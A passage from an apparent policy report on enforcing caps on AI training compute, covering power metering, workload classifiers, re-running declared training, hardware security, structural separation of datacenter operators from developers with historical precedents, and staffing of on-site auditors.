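The energy that one operation takes depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls, so the same amount of energy can support very different amounts of computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements on Nvidia's A100, an older chip than the H100, to estimate how much undeclared work could fit inside a power reading that looked normal. Even when the verifier had checked the number format of the declared work, the room for undeclared work was at least 41 per cent of what the machine could do at full speed, and possibly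 as much as 116 per cent. It can exceed 100 per cent because the undeclared work might use a faster number format.

If the verifier could also observe the chip's clock speed and how far its data had to travel, and could re-run the declared work, the gap would shrink to 7.1 per cent for undeclared work of a kind already measured. It would fall to 5.9 per cent if the verifier could also assume that the chip had a job loaded the whole time, because a cold chip draws less power. No verifier can yet meet all these conditions. If the lower figure held for 200,000 H100s, which nobody has tested, an operator could hide a run of 10^24 FLOP in about a day, or one of 10^26 in about 100 days. A verifier therefore couldn't enforce a strict cap with power readings alone, even under very favourable conditions. Verifiers can still use them to expose a crude lie, such as declaring a busy cluster idle.

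### Why 95 per cent accuracy may not be enough

A regulator also wants to know what kind of work the chips were doing. A workload classifier is a program trained on examples to recognise types of work from signals such as power use, memory use and network traffic. Much of the early optimism about these classifiers came from the MIT Supercloud dataset, a set of recordings from a research cluster. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) describes 3,430 labelled jobs that used ten different neural network models. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on this data reached 95 per cent accuracy.

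*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) presents this result as accuracy in identifying AI training. Heim and colleagues describe the task as distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs, which is different from distinguishing training from everything else in a datacenter. They also doubt that the result would carry over to commercial clusters. The researchers mostly ran the labelled jobs themselves, so the software and data were probably more uniform than in real use, and they used only a few hardware set-ups.

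A 5 per cent error rate would also swamp the regulator with false alarms. Suppose a cluster runs 10,000 jobs in a quarter, and ten of them belong to an undeclared training run. A classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of job would flag nine or ten of those and about 500 others, so only about one alarm in 50 would be real.

An uncooperative operator is a more serious problem, because the classifier was trained on data from people who weren't trying to deceive it. Rahman and Tajdari tested a classifier against deliberate deception. They made about 1,400 recordings on nine types of Nvidia chip, using readings that the chips already produce once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy overall. They then developed 20 kinds of disguise over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each round.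 It usually still did well on disguises it had never seen, but its accuracy fell to 43 per cent in the hardest case.

These results assume that the operator can't tamper with the readings. A cloud company monitoring a customer on its own machines can assume this, but a regulator can't when the developer runs the cluster. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the readings pass through software the operator controls, which could invent them or replay old ones. A better classifier wouldn't help, because its input would be false. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that classifiers become less accurate when a developer spreads its training over several providers.

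### Sealed meters

The regulator can avoid relying on the operator's software by attaching its own instruments. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. They also tried four disguises, each of which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. With an extra test designed for the disguise that was hardest to detect, the classifier identified at least 98 per cent of the disguised training. The regulator would need physical access to the machines and probably a permanent presence at the site.

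Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded permitted work on another H200 and had a program flag anything that looked different, rather than teaching it to recognise forbidden work. This way the verifier doesn't need to anticipate every disguise. The program detected all 188 episodes of training mixed in with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

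That is a good result for one chip running a very small model. On 200,000 chips, the same rate would produce about 545,000 false alarms a day. A regulator could probably ignore isolated alarms, because a run on 2,000 chips should set off many meters at once. But nobody has shown that this works at scale.

The method also depends on a complete and uncorrupted recording of the permitted work. If the recording omits some permitted work, the monitor may raise constant false alarms, which the regulator will notice. If the operator has corrupted the recording, the monitor may miss training without any sign of a fault. Kimpson suggests testing the monitor with work the verifier knows is training. This exposes only some faulty monitors, so the regulator should control how the first recording is made.

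Meters on every chip would be expensive, but a fast meter on the whole building's supply might provide part of the check. In large training runs, many chips work and pause together about once a second, which gives the power draw a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in simulations, with false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute windows. Even with the most effective of eight disguises, they caught at least 87 per cent of runs within a day. In small experiments, that disguise also raised the computation needed for an equally good model by at least 93 per cent, a serious drawback under a cap because the extra computation counts towards the total.

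However, all of that study's power data came from a model of a datacenter, and other regular work can produce a similar rhythm. An AI developer will also be training something lawful most of the time. The regulator would then learn nothing new from the alarm, because it doesn't show which model the chips are training or how much computation has gone into it.

### Re-running a sample of declared work

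A meter can show that chips were busy, and perhaps that they were training a model, but not that it was the model the developer named. Scher and Thiergart, drawing on a 2023 proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, suggest that a verifier check this by re-running part of the declared training in a datacenter that both sides trust. The developer would save copies of the partly trained model. The verifier would choose a stretch of training at random, start from the copy saved at its beginning, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result matched the next copy.

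The verifier needs to re-run only a small sample of the work if the cap is high. If the example cluster's 90 days of work is divided into a million equal blocks, a developer hiding a run at a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have to falsely declare about 16 per cent of them. A random sample of 17 blocks would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false block, and the verifier could re-run the sample on 1,000 chips in about seven hours. With a cap of 10^24, only 0.16 per cent of the blocks would be false. The verifier would need to re-run about 1,840 blocks for the same chance of finding one, which would take 1,000 chips 33 days. Smaller blocks would reduce the work, but the developer would have to save more copies.

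This assumes the verifier will recognise a false block when it re-runs one. Two honest runs of the same code can differ slightly, so the verifier must decide how close a match to accept. Detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run is also an open research problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

The method also exposes a developer's most valuable secrets, because the verifier needs the code, the data and the partly trained model. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted datacenter "a tall order", but they are describing rival states that each fear theft by the other. A national regulator with its own secure cluster would have an easier task, because it would only have to persuade the developer to trust the cluster.

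Re-running can't reveal work that the developer never declared, but meters and chip counts can help detect it. Re-running also makes the meters more useful, because Kimpson, Baker and Graham's estimates for power readings assume that the declared work took place, which a power meter can't confirm by itself.

### Tamper-resistant hardware

The most precise record would come from the chips, if their owner couldn't falsify it. Baker and colleagues think security features built into AI chips could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method they consider. Some of the needed technology already exists. According to Heim and colleagues, the H100 has a protected mode that can prove which code it ran without revealing the data, although in 2024 nobody had fully tested this for checking AI training.

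Manufacturers designed these features mainly to protect customers from thieves and hackers. Under a cap, the features would have to withstand attacks by the chip's owner, which has the chip and can take as long as it likes. Baker and colleagues warn that chips that aren't secure enough may need replacing. The verifier would also have to trust the supplier or check that the finished chip matches its published design, which is another open problem. A developer that designs its own chips would also be designing the features used to check its compliance.

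Scher and Thiergart prefer adding a secure processor next to existing chips. The processor could save samples of a chip's memory for later comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips that chip may connect to. It would sit inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. In November 2024, they thought one version could be designed and tested in less than two years. In October 2026, Kimpson, Baker and Graham wrote that tamper-resistant ways of reading a chip's activity did not yet exist. A regulator that has to start work in 2027 shouldn't count on having them.

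### Adding up the records

The accounts below show how the records would work together for the example cluster. The figures are invented except the total of 432 million chip-hours, which comes from 200,000 chips working for 90 days.

| Use | Chip-hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training | 200 million | A re-run sample |
| Answering users' requests | 180 million | Sealed meters and network traffic |
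| Idle time and repairs | 30 million | Power data and maintenance records |
| Unexplained | 22 million | None |

The inspectors' count could also be off by 0.5 per cent, or 1,000 chips, which adds about 2 million chip-hours and brings the total that might be unaccounted for to 24 million. At half their 8-bit peak, the chips could perform about 0.86 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. If the accepted entries are correct, the regulator can narrowly rule out a separate, undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP in this quarter. It would have to ask about the missing hours before more accumulated in the next quarter.

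The same accounts are almost useless for checking a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The unexplained hours are enough for 86 complete runs, and the error in the chip count alone is enough for seven. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. At the example's speed, 5,000 H100s running for 90 days would perform about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a run at the strict cap is much smaller than the runs those methods were designed to detect.

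On a large cluster, a regulator with a strict cap would do better to restrict what most of the chips can do than to account for every hour. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections would be enough to send text to users but not to train one model efficiently across many groups. At the speeds used here, a group of 128 H100s would need about 229 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, or about 91 days at half their 8-bit peak. An inspection every two months could then catch a group that was training when it should have been serving users.

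Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, and the inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. The developer could keep one larger group for its lawful training, and the regulator could concentrate its meters and re-runs there. The developer would lose much of its freedom to move chips between uses, which would matter to a company that built one huge cluster to have that freedom. The limits would also have to tighten if researchers found ways to train across slower connections.

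## Separating the operator from the developer

When a developer runs its own cluster, its own employees have to read the meters, keep the logs and stop any run that passes the cap. A government could require the company to separate these employees from the people who train its models. This could mean anything from setting up a compliance unit to selling its datacenters. No country seems to have tried this for a training limit, but similar separations in nuclear power, stock markets and electricity give some idea of how much separation is enough.

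### Five forms of separation

| Form, weakest first | Who holds the records | Who can halt a run | Cost of a side deal | Chance of detection | Main expense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance unit that reports to the board | Datacenter staff, with copies for the unit | The board | Almost nothing | Slightly higher | A few salaries |
| Metering team with its own management and pay | The team | The team, unless the board overrules it | Low | Higher if the team can talk to the regulator | Salaries and some delay |
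| Legally separate datacenter subsidiary | The subsidiary | The subsidiary's directors | Low, because one parent owns both sides | Higher, because there are contracts and invoices | Duplicate staff, legal and tax work |
| Outside company that controls only the meters and the stop | The outside company, besides the operator's own logs | The outside company | High if it does no other business with the developer | Much higher | Fees, security and mistaken stops |
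| Separate ownership | The new owner | The new owner | High, unless the new owner depends on the developer | Higher | The sale and lost coordination |

In the earlier worked example, the single company gained $1.4 billion by breaking the cap, so separation has to remove roughly that much. With a total fine of $12 billion, each extra percentage point on the chance of detection reduces the expected gain by $0.12 billion. A form of separation that raised the chance from 30 to 36 per cent would remove about half of the gain. The cost of a side deal and the reward for reporting would have to remove the rest.

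A compliance unit helps mainly with accidents, because honest directors will hear about a breach that the training managers missed or played down. If the directors want the model, they can overrule the unit, and the regulator may never learn that it objected. The law could make this harder by requiring the unit to send the regulator everything it sends the board.

A metering team would run the meters itself. Its head would answer to independent directors, and the company could dismiss the head only with the regulator's consent. The company would pay the staff in cash, not in shares whose value depends on the next model. The law should also limit moves between the metering and training teams, since people are reluctant to offend a department they hope to join. Boeing's managers could still retaliate through salaries and layoffs after a reorganisation meant to prevent retaliation, so the independent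 directors should control the metering team's salaries and layoffs.

A datacenter subsidiary would have its own directors and accounts, and a contract to supply the parent's training team. The contract would generate invoices, which a self-operated cluster lacks. Anyone who falsified the usage figures would probably have to falsify the accounts too, which financial auditors check. But the parent would still appoint the directors, bear any fine on the subsidiary, and end up with any reward the subsidiary received for reporting the parent. So the cluster would still count as self-operated.

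The chips, building and engineers could stay where they were if an outside company controlled the meters. That company would install and read the sealed meters, keep its own records and be able to stop a run, but it would never schedule a job or repair a machine. The regulator should choose the company and pay it from a levy on developers. Otherwise a developer could look for a lenient company, as drivers in New York could look for a lenient garage.

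Cutting the power to stop a training run could damage equipment, and it would also cut off users whose requests the same site answers. Disabling the network links between groups of chips would be better, because it would stop a large training run but interrupt few answers to users. The outside company could hold the keys to the network switches, and permission to use the links could expire unless the company renewed it, so the developer couldn't keep a run going by locking the company out. The developer should get enough warning to save the partly trained model, so that a mistaken stop loses hours of work rather than weeks. Assuming an H100 rents for $2 an hour, stopping 200,000 of them by mistake would still cost $400,000 an hour.

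The outside company need not be expensive. Fifty people at $300,000 each, again an invented figure, would cost $15 million a year, not including the meters. At the chip price given earlier, 200,000 H100s cost about $6 billion, so the staff would cost about 0.25 per cent of that each year.

Separate ownership would require the developer to sell its datacenters, or a cloud company to sell its AI laboratory and its shares in other developers. The datacenters' new owner would have its own shareholders, so it would benefit from a reward for reporting. But if the seller were its only customer, the new owner would be a linked operator from the start.

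### Licences, prudential rules and competition law

Few companies would choose the stronger forms of separation voluntarily. A government could require separation by using several rules that Heim and colleagues propose for operators that are closely tied to a developer or are the same company.

One option is an operating licence like those that governments require for critical infrastructure such as water supply. The regulator could make a metering team or an outside company a condition of the licence. A developer might not believe a threat to withdraw the whole licence, because that would shut down every customer's work, including that of hospitals and banks that use the same cloud. A threat to suspend only the right to host training runs above a certain size would be more credible.

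Heim and colleagues think prudential rules may be needed in the longer term. In banking, these rules control how a bank is run before anything goes wrong, for instance how much capital it holds. Heim and colleagues want the rules to ensure that operators are fit to act on the regulator's behalf, but don't say what the rules would contain. Rules for datacenters could set a minimum number of metering staff, limit how much of an operator's income comes from one developer, and require the operator to hold enough capital to pay a fine.

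Heim and colleagues say the rules should also keep operators "sufficiently" independent of their customers, but they don't specify how much independence is enough. Their proposed penalty of withholding advanced chips from operators that break the rules would work well against a company that buys from Nvidia. Google designs most of its own chips, so a government would have to stop the factories from making them.

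Finally, Heim and colleagues suggest limiting the partnerships that create the strongest incentives for collusion, including through competition law. They point out that many industries restrict what the owner of a platform may do on it, and think a similar approach could work for cloud computing. They expect their scheme as a whole to have little effect on competition, because it would cover only operators with very large clusters and customers whose jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more.

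Competition law is an awkward tool for this because it is designed to prevent harm to competition, not to make false reports less likely. Meyers and Bourreau (2025), in *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, argue that the largest cloud companies have so far done more good than harm to competition in AI by making it easier for smaller developers to enter the market. They want authorities to judge partnerships case by case, since common ownership of cloud and AI businesses can also lower prices and spread new services. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that gave the project support or input, though the views are the authors' own. Even if Meyers and Bourreau are right, a partnership can be good for competition and still leave the regulator without an operator it can trust to report honestly. A legislature that wants separation to help enforce a cap should therefore require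 it in the law that sets the cap.

### The Atomic Energy Commission, 1954–1979

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. The director of the AEC's Regulatory Division answered to the same commissioners who were responsible for developing reactors. A company whose compliance unit reports to the board has much the same structure.

The regulatory division always had less money than the development side. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) called it "weak and undernourished". In 1969, the AEC spent $239 million on developing and regulating civilian reactors, of which $9 million, or 3.8 per cent, went to regulation. By 1974, regulation's share had grown to 14 per cent. The division had one laboratory, worth $1.7 million, while the AEC as a whole had technical facilities worth $9.7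 billion. Between 1965 and 1970, the division's staff grew by about 50 per cent while its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 per cent, according to a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the division's work.

The division also depended on the development side for its evidence. Over the division's objections, the AEC took money from safety research on existing reactors and spent it on a new type, the fast breeder. In late 1970 and early 1971, small-scale tests suggested that emergency cooling might fail. About 90 per cent of the emergency water flowed out through the same break that had drained the test reactor, without reaching the core. The test equipment differed in many ways from a real reactor, so the tests didn't prove that existing plants were unsafe. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and withheld information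 from the congressional committee that oversaw it.

By 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should do the two jobs, according to the NRC. Their reasons differed. President Nixon had asked for a separate agency partly to speed up licensing during the energy crisis. President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, and the NRC and a new energy research agency began work on 19 January 1975. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) tells the story in detail.

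The original bill would have renamed the Regulatory Division but otherwise left it unchanged, relying on the research agency or outside contractors for safety research. The Senate Committee on Government Operations thought this would leave the separation incomplete. Its version gave the regulator its own research staff and guaranteed it access to the other agency's information and facilities. It also required nuclear companies and their employees to report defects promptly. The committee expected the two new agencies to cost only about $4 million a year more than the old arrangement, after savings. A metering team or outside company would likewise need its own instruments, and its own experts so that it doesn't have to rely on the developer's engineers to interpret the readings.

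The split gave the NRC the final say on safety, so a development programme was less likely to override safety concerns. But nearly all of the NRC's staff came from the old division, and some senior officials kept the AEC's habit of promoting the industry. In March 1979, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had neglected wider safety issues. One NRC commissioner told the investigators that the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The NRC then expanded its resident inspector programme to base at least two inspectors at each plant.

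We can't tell from one accident whether the AEC would have done worse if it had not been split. The AEC's history is better evidence against the compliance unit than for any particular replacement.

### Nasdaq, 1994–2006

In the early 1990s, Nasdaq was an electronic stock market where dealers posted the prices at which they would buy and sell each share. They earned the difference, called the spread. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) owned the market and also regulated it, and the dealers were among its members.

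Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, looked at 100 of the most actively traded Nasdaq shares in 1991. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of these shares they almost never used odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8. This kept the spread at 25 cents or more. Prices for similar shares on the New York and American exchanges used all the eighths. Christie and Schultz thought the pattern suggested tacit collusion, although they couldn't prove it. After newspapers reported the finding in May 1994, dealers in several of the largest shares suddenly began using odd eighths, and spreads on those shares fell by about half.

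The NASD had far better records, but two academics were able to expose the pattern because the quotes were available to outsiders. Outsiders cannot see a developer's training logs, so a similar pattern in them could last much longer.

The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, investigated. The NASD asked a committee under former senator Warren Rudman to review its structure. In September 1995 the committee concluded that the disciplinary system "works well, albeit not perfectly", and said change was needed mainly because Nasdaq had grown so fast, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported. It still recommended completely separating regulation from the market, according to the SEC Historical Society. In January 1996 the NASD became a parent company with two subsidiaries, NASD Regulation and Nasdaq.

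The investigations were enough to make the NASD reorganise seven months before the SEC published its critical report in August 1996, though people sometimes credit the split to that report. The SEC concluded that dealers had too much influence over how the NASD regulated them, and the NASD promised to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years.

This was a version of the third form in the table, with one parent owning both the market and its regulator. The regulator was well funded, with Nasdaq paying NASD Regulation more than $138 million for its services in 2002 and 2003. But in February 2005 the SEC reported that Nasdaq had failed to pass on what its own staff had noticed about suspicious trading. The regulator's funding and separate board didn't help when the information stayed with the market's staff, so a datacenter regulator should take readings directly from the meters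 rather than rely on the operator to send them.

Frank Zarb, who led the NASD, argued that Nasdaq must become a fully separate exchange to remove any possible conflict of interest, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Follow Up*. The SEC (2006) approved rule changes to reflect that separation on 30 June 2006, more than ten years after the first reorganisation.

### Electricity grids, 1996–2014

A company that owns both power stations and high-voltage lines can favour its own stations, for example by telling a competitor that a line is full. The competitor can't easily check this, because the company also measures how full the line is. Regulators in the United States and the EU both began with weak forms of separation, so the two systems provide a useful test.

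In April 1996 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) required utilities to separate the staff who ran the transmission lines from the staff who traded power. The traders could learn about spare capacity only from the same public website their competitors used. FERC considered making utilities split into separate companies, but decided separating the staff would be enough.

By December 1999 FERC had partly changed its mind. In Order 2000, it concluded that utilities still had opportunities to discriminate against competitors, and that competitors didn't trust them. It encouraged utilities to hand control of their lines to independent regional operators, but let them keep ownership. These operators now serve roughly two-thirds of American electricity consumers. Elsewhere, utilities still rely mainly on separate staff. FERC tightened their rules in 2007, partly because each utility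 could choose how to calculate the spare capacity on its lines. A developer might have the same freedom in counting FLOP.

The EU tried more of the forms in the table. A 1996 law required separate management and accounts for the grid. A second law, in 2003, required a legally separate company for the grid, though it could still belong to the same parent. In January 2007 the European Commission reported that this hadn't worked well enough, because grid companies still had reason to favour their sister companies and to delay building lines that would let competitors in.

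The Commission wanted ownership separation, but France, Germany and several other countries resisted. The resulting 2009 law let a company sell its grid, keep it but hand control to an independent operator, or keep it in a subsidiary under much stricter rules. Such a subsidiary needs its own staff and equipment and a compliance officer approved by the national regulator. Its managers can't take a job elsewhere in the group for four years after they leave. A 2014 Commission review found that these subsidiaries were working reasonably well. The difference between the 2003 and 2009 rules suggests that a separate subsidiary can be useful if the law also covers careers, equipment and dismissals.

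Competition law sometimes went further than the energy laws. The German company E.ON agreed in 2008 to sell its high-voltage grid to settle an EU competition case, and the Dutch grid company TenneT took it over in 2010. The European Commission had evidence of specific conduct by E.ON, and it would need something similar to force a cloud company to sell its datacenters.

Separating ownership also has a drawback. In *Ownership Unbundling and Investment in Electricity Markets*, Gugler, Rammerstorfer and Schmitt (2013) studied 16 European countries and concluded that separation increases competition but loses some of the savings from planning power lines and power stations together.

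An independent operator can still be given false information. During California's power crisis of 2000–01, traders at the energy company Enron submitted false schedules to the state's independent grid operator, including some for power they never meant to deliver. An outside company running a datacenter would be just as vulnerable if it only collected the developer's declarations, so it needs its own meters.

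The weaker forms of separation would probably work less well for datacenters than they did for the grid. A power company that couldn't get access to a line knew it had lost business and could complain, but a secret training run leaves no such victim to report that the separation isn't working.

### Objections to separation

Developers' strongest practical objection to this separation is that chips, networks and training software work best when one company designs them together. Google, for example, designs its chips, the links between them and the software that divides a model among them as one system. Machines also fail often during large runs, and engineers fix problems faster when they can change the software and the hardware settings on the same day. If two companies had to agree on every change, training could become slower and more expensive.

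This is a good argument against forcing Google to sell its datacenters, but separate companies can also train leading models together. OpenAI did so on Microsoft's machines, and Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's. The staff exchanges in the FTC's report probably helped the engineering, but they also show how closely an operator and developer can work together while remaining separate companies. An outside company that only reads meters would interfere much less, because the developer wouldn't need its permission to change a design. The outside company would need notice of changes that affect the readings, such as a new type of chip.

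Separation could also make a model easier to steal, since more people would have access to the site. The risk depends on what they can see. To measure computation, an outside company needs readings of power and network traffic, and perhaps hashes of the logs. It doesn't need to log in to a machine or see the weights. But its technicians would work close to the machines, and a spy among them could attach a hidden device, so the developer's guards should watch every installation. Re-running declared work would expose the model, so the regulator should do that itself, on its own secure cluster, rather than contract it to the outside company.

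A hacker or hostile government that took control of the stop could interrupt training at several companies at once. The outside company could require two employees to approve each stop, and keep separate keys for each site. It should also have a backup way to renew permission, so that a fault in its own office doesn't halt every lawful run.

Dependence on one customer is harder to solve. A grid company serves many power stations, and a regulator usually sets its income, so no single power station can threaten to ruin it. The operator of a datacenter built for one frontier developer can't quickly find another customer. A limit on the share of an operator's income that may come from one developer would be hard to meet. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that OpenAI spent close to $17 billion with Microsoft. An independent operator that earned that much from one developer would need total revenue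 of about $170 billion to stay below the 10 per cent limit suggested earlier. Very few companies are that large, and several of those train their own models.

The outside company is easier to protect, because its income can come entirely from the regulator's levy. It should serve several developers under fixed-length contracts and sell them nothing else. A developer could still promise the outside company's staff well-paid jobs later. The EU's four-year rule for grid managers could be adapted to prevent this, although the outside company would have to pay more to recruit people who accepted the rule.

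### Matching the form to the cluster

For a large self-operated cluster, the outside company looks like the best choice. It puts the records and the ability to stop training beyond the developer's control without breaking up a joint design, and it is cheap compared with the chips. The developer should also have an internal metering team, so that someone who isn't trying to finish the next model can explain odd readings to the outside company. A separate subsidiary would add useful invoices, but only under rules as strict as the EU's from 2009. A forced sale makes more sense as a penalty for a company that repeatedly blocks the meters.

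A linked operator already keeps its own records, so the main task is to weaken its reasons to hide a breach. If the operator has only a small stake, it may be enough to have a metering team whose pay doesn't depend on the developer's success. In the earlier example, an operator that owned more than about 23 per cent of the developer would stay quiet without a bribe. A regulator should require an operator with a stake that large either to reduce it or to accept an outside company. Exchanging voting shares for non-voting ones would not help, because the operator would still lose as much money if the developer were fined.

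A licence and a compliance unit with a duty to report are a reasonable start for an independent operator. The operator's weakness is its fear of losing a customer, and a separate subsidiary would share that fear. If one developer comes to provide a large part of the operator's income, the regulator should bring in an outside company.

Small clusters need a cheaper arrangement. A thousand H100s cost about $31 million, so a dedicated staff costing $15 million a year would be far too expensive. If the same 50 people looked after 50 such clusters, each cluster's share would be $300,000 a year, or about 1 per cent of the price of its chips.

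A shared site such as Colossus 2 should follow the rules for self-operated clusters in every part of the building. Otherwise the operator could move a training run to the part that is less closely watched.

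## Stationing independent auditors at the datacenter

An outside company reading sealed meters from its own office can't see whether someone has run a cable around a meter or filled a storeroom with undeclared chips, so a regulator also needs people in the building. An on-site auditor is an outside inspector with continuing access to a datacenter and its records. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing physical access to monitored facilities. Belfield's more gradual national route would also lead to audits.

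### The job, step by step

The example cluster of 200,000 H100s has 25,000 servers if each server holds eight chips. The auditors start by comparing the serial numbers on the machines with the operator's inventory and the chip-maker's sales records, and they choose the order in which they visit the halls. They also look for unlisted chips, so they have to enter every room with enough power and cooling to run a server, regardless of how the room is labeled on the floor plan.

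After one full count, auditors can rely on random samples. If someone had removed or swapped 1 per cent of the servers, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 25 servers were missing, the auditors would need to check about 2,800 for the same chance. Those 25 servers hold 200 chips, which would need about two months to reach 10^24 FLOP running at half their peak 8-bit speed. Enforcing a strict cap would therefore require checking about 2,800 servers every two months.

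The auditors then put numbered seals on meters, cable joints, network switches and cabinet doors, photograph each seal, and return at irregular intervals to check for broken seals. They take their own meter readings even if an outside company runs the meters, because that company could also make mistakes or take a bribe.

They then match the declared runs to permits. Suppose a permit allows 600 chips to train one model for 30 days, or about 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP at the speeds used earlier. If the meters show the same pattern of activity on 1,000 chips, the run would reach 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP over the 30 days, just above MIRI's proposed cap.

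The auditors have the developer submit hashes of all its saved copies of the partly trained model before they randomly choose which stretches of training to re-run. If the developer knew the choice in advance, it could prepare honest records for those stretches and invent the rest.

When the figures don't match, the auditors ask for an explanation by a fixed date and check it against maintenance tickets, work rosters and private interviews with engineers. Most mismatches will have an ordinary cause, such as a failed sensor or a mislabelled job.

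The last step is to stop a run. The auditors should normally ask the regulator to order a halt. But the whole cluster could reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP in 3.5 hours, before an official had read the request. Under a cap this strict, the auditors need the power to pause the suspicious chips themselves for up to a day, after which only the regulator could extend the pause. At $2 an hour for each chip, mistakenly pausing 1,000 chips for a day would cost $48,000. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the auditors could usually wait for the regulator, because the cluster would need about 15 days to reach it.

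| Step | Access the auditors need | How to protect secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the inventory | Every room, serial numbers, delivery records | No access to running machines; staff cover unusual equipment |
| Seal and read meters | Wiring plans, power feeds, network switches | Detailed readings stay on site; only totals leave |
| Match runs to permits | Job schedules, chip-hours, declared parameters and tokens | Code names for models; read-only screens in a locked office |
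| Choose samples to re-run | Hashes and a list of saved copies | Code, data and weights go only to the regulator's secure cluster |
| Investigate gaps | Tickets, rosters, private interviews | Auditors see only the records that bear on the gap |
| Pause or halt | A direct line to the regulator and to whoever holds the network keys | The order names the chips to stop, not what they were training |

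One group should choose the samples and another should re-run them, because an auditor who never handles the code and weights can't leak them.

### Staffing one large site

The estimate below is for the same 200,000 chips and assumes that an auditor works about 34 hours a week, or 147 hours a month, after subtracting holidays and training. The workloads are guesses, but readers who disagree with one can change it and recalculate the total.

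| Task | Assumption | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Two people on site at all hours | 168 hours a week for each post | 10 |
| Seals, meters and inventory samples | One meter for every 128 chips, checked monthly by a pair at 10 an hour; 2,800 servers every two months at 20 an hour | 4 |
| Matching runs to permits | 10,000 jobs a quarter, of which software passes 95 per cent and a person spends two hours on each of the rest | 3 |
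| Choosing and preparing re-runs | A small engineering team | 3 |
| Investigating gaps | Interviews and document checks | 3 |
| Management | A head and a deputy | 2 |
| **Total** | | **25** |

The team would cost $7.5 million a year at the previous section's assumed salary of $300,000 each, which is about an eighth of 1 per cent of the price of the chips. The team would need temporary help for the first full count. If a pair can check 120 servers a day, ten pairs would finish in about 21 working days.

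Night and weekend shifts take up the largest share of the staffing. Cameras and alarms could replace most of them, leaving two people on those shifts and 17 on the whole team. This would save money, but it is a bad idea under a strict cap because a large cluster could break the cap in a single night.

### What nuclear inspectors do

The NRC's resident inspectors have worked at American nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. A site usually has two, though some sites with several reactors have more. An inspector may stay at one site for no more than seven years. The NRC's rules require the plant to give inspectors office space and the same immediate access that regular employees have. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is on the way unless the inspector asks them to.

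Two or three resident inspectors can't inspect a whole reactor, so they watch daily work, attend meetings and follow up anything odd, while specialists from regional offices visit for particular inspections. A datacenter team could work the same way if the regulator oversaw several sites. For example, the engineers who do the re-running could serve five sites from one secure cluster.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a task closer to compute accounting. It checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. Each plant keeps a running account of the material it holds, and inspectors compare the account with what they can measure. They call the difference "material unaccounted for", and a difference too large for measurement error to explain leads to an investigation. The unexplained chip-hours in the earlier accounts are the equivalent for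 compute.

Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. Staff photograph the random scratches inside each traditional metal seal before use and check them against the photograph after removal, so that a forger can't simply replace a broken seal. The cameras sit in sealed housings and protect their images against alteration.

Some visits come with little or no warning. At centrifuge plants that enrich uranium, where the centrifuge design is secret, the operator has to let inspectors into the centrifuge hall within about two hours of a request. That gives staff enough time to cover sensitive parts, but not to dismantle the pipework needed to make weapons-grade uranium.

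An operator can stop a training job in seconds, so auditors who give two hours' notice would not catch a run in progress. Surprise visits to a datacenter can still find hidden chips, rerouted cables and broken seals, which take longer to fix. Detecting the run itself requires the meters to record continuously.

The IAEA also depends on the cooperation of the country it inspects. In June 2022 Iran had 27 of the agency's cameras removed, and in September 2023 it barred about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors assigned to Iran. Safeguards agreements let a state refuse individual inspectors. A law on datacenters should allow refusals only for stated security reasons, limit their number, and treat removing a camera as a breach in itself.

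### What US law allows

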